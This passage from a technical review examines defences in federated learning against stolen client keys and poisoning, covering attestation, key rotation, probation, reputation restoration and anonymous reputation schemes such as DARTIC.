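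The challenge ties each report to one round, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. The signing key stays in the protected hardware, so a thief with a copied password or ordinary key can't produce a valid report from another device. But the server must also link the report to the particular client. If it checked only that the report came from some approved device, a thief could use a stolen account on their own approved device.

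Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients and two image datasets. Attackers had taken over some clients' software and either redirected the training program to malicious code or replaced its results. The backdoor's success rate was 0% in all eight settings, compared with 8–71% under FedAvg and 0–50% under FLTrust. Sentinel was well placed to detect these attacks because they changed what the recorder monitors.

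In tests on Raspberry Pis, the recorder lengthened training by about 9–20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server took 2–6 milliseconds to check a report. That is a small delay for a server, but the extra training time may be too much for a battery-powered sensor.

Sentinel is the best defense here against a compromised device, but it has two important gaps. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't directly defend against physical attacks. The server also has no access to the client's data, so an attacker who changes the labels before the training program loads them may well produce a valid report. Bouchiha and Blanc similarly point out that in VerifBFL, where clients prove their model's accuracy cryptographically, a client can still plant a backdoor by altering its local data.

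Some devices are too weak to train a model and pass the work to a cloud service. *SoK* (2026) reviews systems of this kind. In one, signed tokens authenticate each request but don't establish that the service did the required training or that the result belongs to the current round. Even a perfectly protected key on the device wouldn't prove what happened on the machine that did the training.

### Cancelling and replacing keys

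When someone discovers that a client's key was stolen, the administrator can revoke it. In Flower, this takes effect even during a training run, and the real client then needs a new key pair. If the reputation score is tied to the old key, revocation stops the thief but also erases the victim's reputation.

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. In the earlier example, suppose clients change keys every ten rounds. A thief with a copied key could attack at most ten times, which would leave the victim's reputation at 0.54. That is still above the threshold, so the victim could recover. Without rotation, a stolen key might work for much longer. Sabo and colleagues warn that if drones use the same keys on every mission, a thief can keep impersonating a drone even after its owner recovers it.

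The server needs a safe way to approve the new key. If a signature from the old key is enough, the thief can register its own replacement first and lock the victim out. An administrator could confirm each change over another channel, or the client could keep a separate recovery key offline.

The server can preserve a client's reputation by attaching it to an account instead of a key. In a central account system like the one in *Enhancing trust by a Keycloak-Flower integration for federated machine learning*, an administrator could cancel a hospital's old credential and issue a new one without changing the hospital's identity.

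A decentralised identifier does much the same without one central administrator. It is a permanent label, and a shared registry records which public key currently belongs to it. The client can change its key and keep the label, along with any score attached to it. A thief can still use a stolen key until the client replaces it, and a thief who can also change the registry entry takes over the whole identity.

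### Caution after a disconnection

Flower's server recorded both the disconnection and the new connection, but didn't flag them as suspicious. A reputation system could put returning clients on probation. For several rounds, it would score their updates without adding them to the model, or give them only a newcomer's weight. It could also keep these scores separate until it accepted the client as genuine, so that a thief's bad rounds wouldn't affect the victim's main record.

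Probation burdens honest clients with poor connections. If each client had a 5% chance of disconnecting in any round and probation lasted ten rounds, about 40% of clients would be on probation at any time. A thief could also behave well until probation ended. A thief without suitable data could copy the shared model's last change, as free-riders do.

The server can make imitation harder by comparing a returning client's updates with those it sent before the disconnection. A thief who lacks the victim's data will probably send updates that look different. FLARE already uses such a comparison as one of its three kinds of evidence, but that may not be enough to stop a thief. If all three had equal weight, a client with a consistency score of 0 and perfect scores for the other two would have a reputation of 0.67, and with the threshold of 0.65 from the earlier FLARE example, the server would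 still count its updates in full. A sudden change after a reconnection should probably trigger a separate check rather than only lower the average.

An honest client's updates can change when a hospital opens a new department or a drone moves from fields to a city. They also change as the model improves. Comparing a client's new updates with its past ones is even less reliable when the device is compromised, because the attacker has the victim's data and could add a small amount of poison to otherwise normal updates.

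*FedEDAuth* (2026), designed to detect counterfeit computer chips, compares numerical summaries of clients' images instead of their updates. In a test with 50 clients, the five with poisoned data ranked as the five most suspicious. The method could therefore catch a client that holds a valid key but has bad data. But some client always ranks first, so the server also needs a rule for deciding when no client is malicious. Because the method compares clients with each other, honest clients with unusual data are again at risk of looking suspicious.

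### Giving the victim its score back

Once the real client has a new key, the server has to decide what reputation to give it. In the running example, the server could keep the damaged score (0.49), start the client again as a newcomer (0.5) or restore the score from before the theft (0.9). Only the last option undoes the harm, because a newcomer's score is barely higher than the damaged one.

To restore a client's score after a theft, the server needs to know when the theft began. It should save the score at every disconnection, or keep a full history of round scores, because a single running average doesn't show which part came from the thief. Suppose the thief attacked from round 101 to round 112. If the server restored the score from the end of round 105, the client would get 0.70 instead of 0.9, because five of the attacks would still count. In a case like the Newcastle experiment, the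 connection log gives a clear starting point. A compromised device may never disconnect, so it could be impossible to establish when it was taken over.

The server must also guard against false claims of theft. A malicious client could poison the model until the server excluded it, then say that someone had stolen its key. If the server restored its reputation to 0.9 each time, the client would get another 12 attacks per claim. Useful evidence of a real theft would include a disconnection just before the attacks, a refused attempt by the original device to reconnect, or a missing attestation report. But a dishonest client can stage some of this by disconnecting and running its key on a second machine.

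One compromise would be to keep separate records of a client's data quality and its security. The server could restore the client's score for data quality but put the client on probation until it had improved its security. An honest hospital that protects its keys poorly still has useful data, but its identity is more likely to be stolen again.

RFFL never readmits a client it has removed, so a victim removed for an impostor's attacks can't have its score restored. Other systems may allow this, but restoring the score doesn't repair the model. The server may have to return to a version from before the first attack, which would also discard honest clients' updates since then.

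### Keeping a reputation without a lasting name

The more firmly a server can identify a client, the more easily it can detect an impostor and restore the victim's score, but also the more easily it can track the client from task to task. If the reputation records are public, competitors may learn which hospital took part in a project, and others may learn when and where volunteers use their phones.

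Anonymous reputation systems try to let participants carry a score without letting others track them. *AnonRep* (Zhai, Wolinsky and Chen, 2016) was an early example, designed for people rating each other's contributions online. More recent schemes extend the idea to sensors and federated learning.

*Low-cost anonymous reputation update for IoT applications* (Shafarenko, 2025) proposes an anonymous reputation system for devices that report measurements. The system tracks each sender's reputation, but nobody can link a report to its sender or to the sender's other reports. The calculations are simple enough for a key fob, whose battery should last more than three years, based on manufacturers' data for the components.

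*FedPoP* (2025) lets a client prove that it helped train a model without revealing which participant it was. The proof is meant to stop attackers from impersonating a participant to claim credit. *FedPoP* assumes that clients don't poison the model, so it doesn't help the server decide whose next update to trust.

Bouchiha, Rabah and colleagues (2026), in *DARTIC*, go further and attach a changing reputation to many temporary names, or pseudonyms. A client uses the system as follows:

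1. It proves to a committee that it is a unique person, for example with data from a government account. The committee issues only one master credential per person, and more than a set number of its members must sign it.
2. The client uses this credential to get an access token for one type of work, such as federated learning. It can have only one per type.
3. It proves that it owns a valid access token without revealing which one, and receives a first reputation token under a new pseudonym.
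4. After a task, a group of independent nodes updates the score attached to the current pseudonym.
5. To change its pseudonym, the client exchanges its reputation token for a new one with the same score.

Steps 3 and 5 use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In step 5, the client proves that its old token is on the public list and that the new one has the same score, and it reveals the old token's serial number. The system rejects any serial number that has already been used, so a client can't save an old token with a good score and use it again after misbehaving. It also can't abandon a bad pseudonym and return under a new one, because it would have no unused token.

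The proofs are practical for ordinary computers. Proving the exchange of a reputation token took about 2.9 seconds, and verifying it took about 1 second. When Bouchiha and colleagues combined 1,024 proofs into one, total verification time fell from 8.7 seconds to 0.96 seconds.

Observers may be able to link a client's pseudonyms, because some of the published transactions include the client's exact score. If one pseudonym creates a token with a score of 0.8731, and a new pseudonym soon appears with the same score, an observer could guess that both belong to the same client. Rounding the scores would help, because more clients would share each value. A client's updates could also link its pseudonyms. The client with 59% of its pictures in one class would probably send recognisable updates under any name. A server could use the same consistency to detect an impostor, so stronger anonymity would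 make that defence harder to use.

DARTIC prevents a client from getting a second identity, which makes theft particularly harmful. If a thief copies the secrets behind a victim's current reputation token and exchanges the token first, the thief gets the victim's score under a new pseudonym. When the victim tries to use the token, the system rejects its serial number as already used. The victim can't find out which new pseudonym belongs to the thief, because the proof hides the connection between the old token and the new pseudonym.

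The victim can't easily start again either. The system removes a pseudonym whose score falls too low. To return, the client needs a new access token, but each client can have only one for each type of work. None of the paper's seven protocols covers replacing a stolen secret. A future version could give each client a separate recovery key, kept offline, that cancels its current token and creates a replacement. The system would have to find and cancel the right token even after the thief had exchanged it several times, without giving anyone else a way to trace honest clients.
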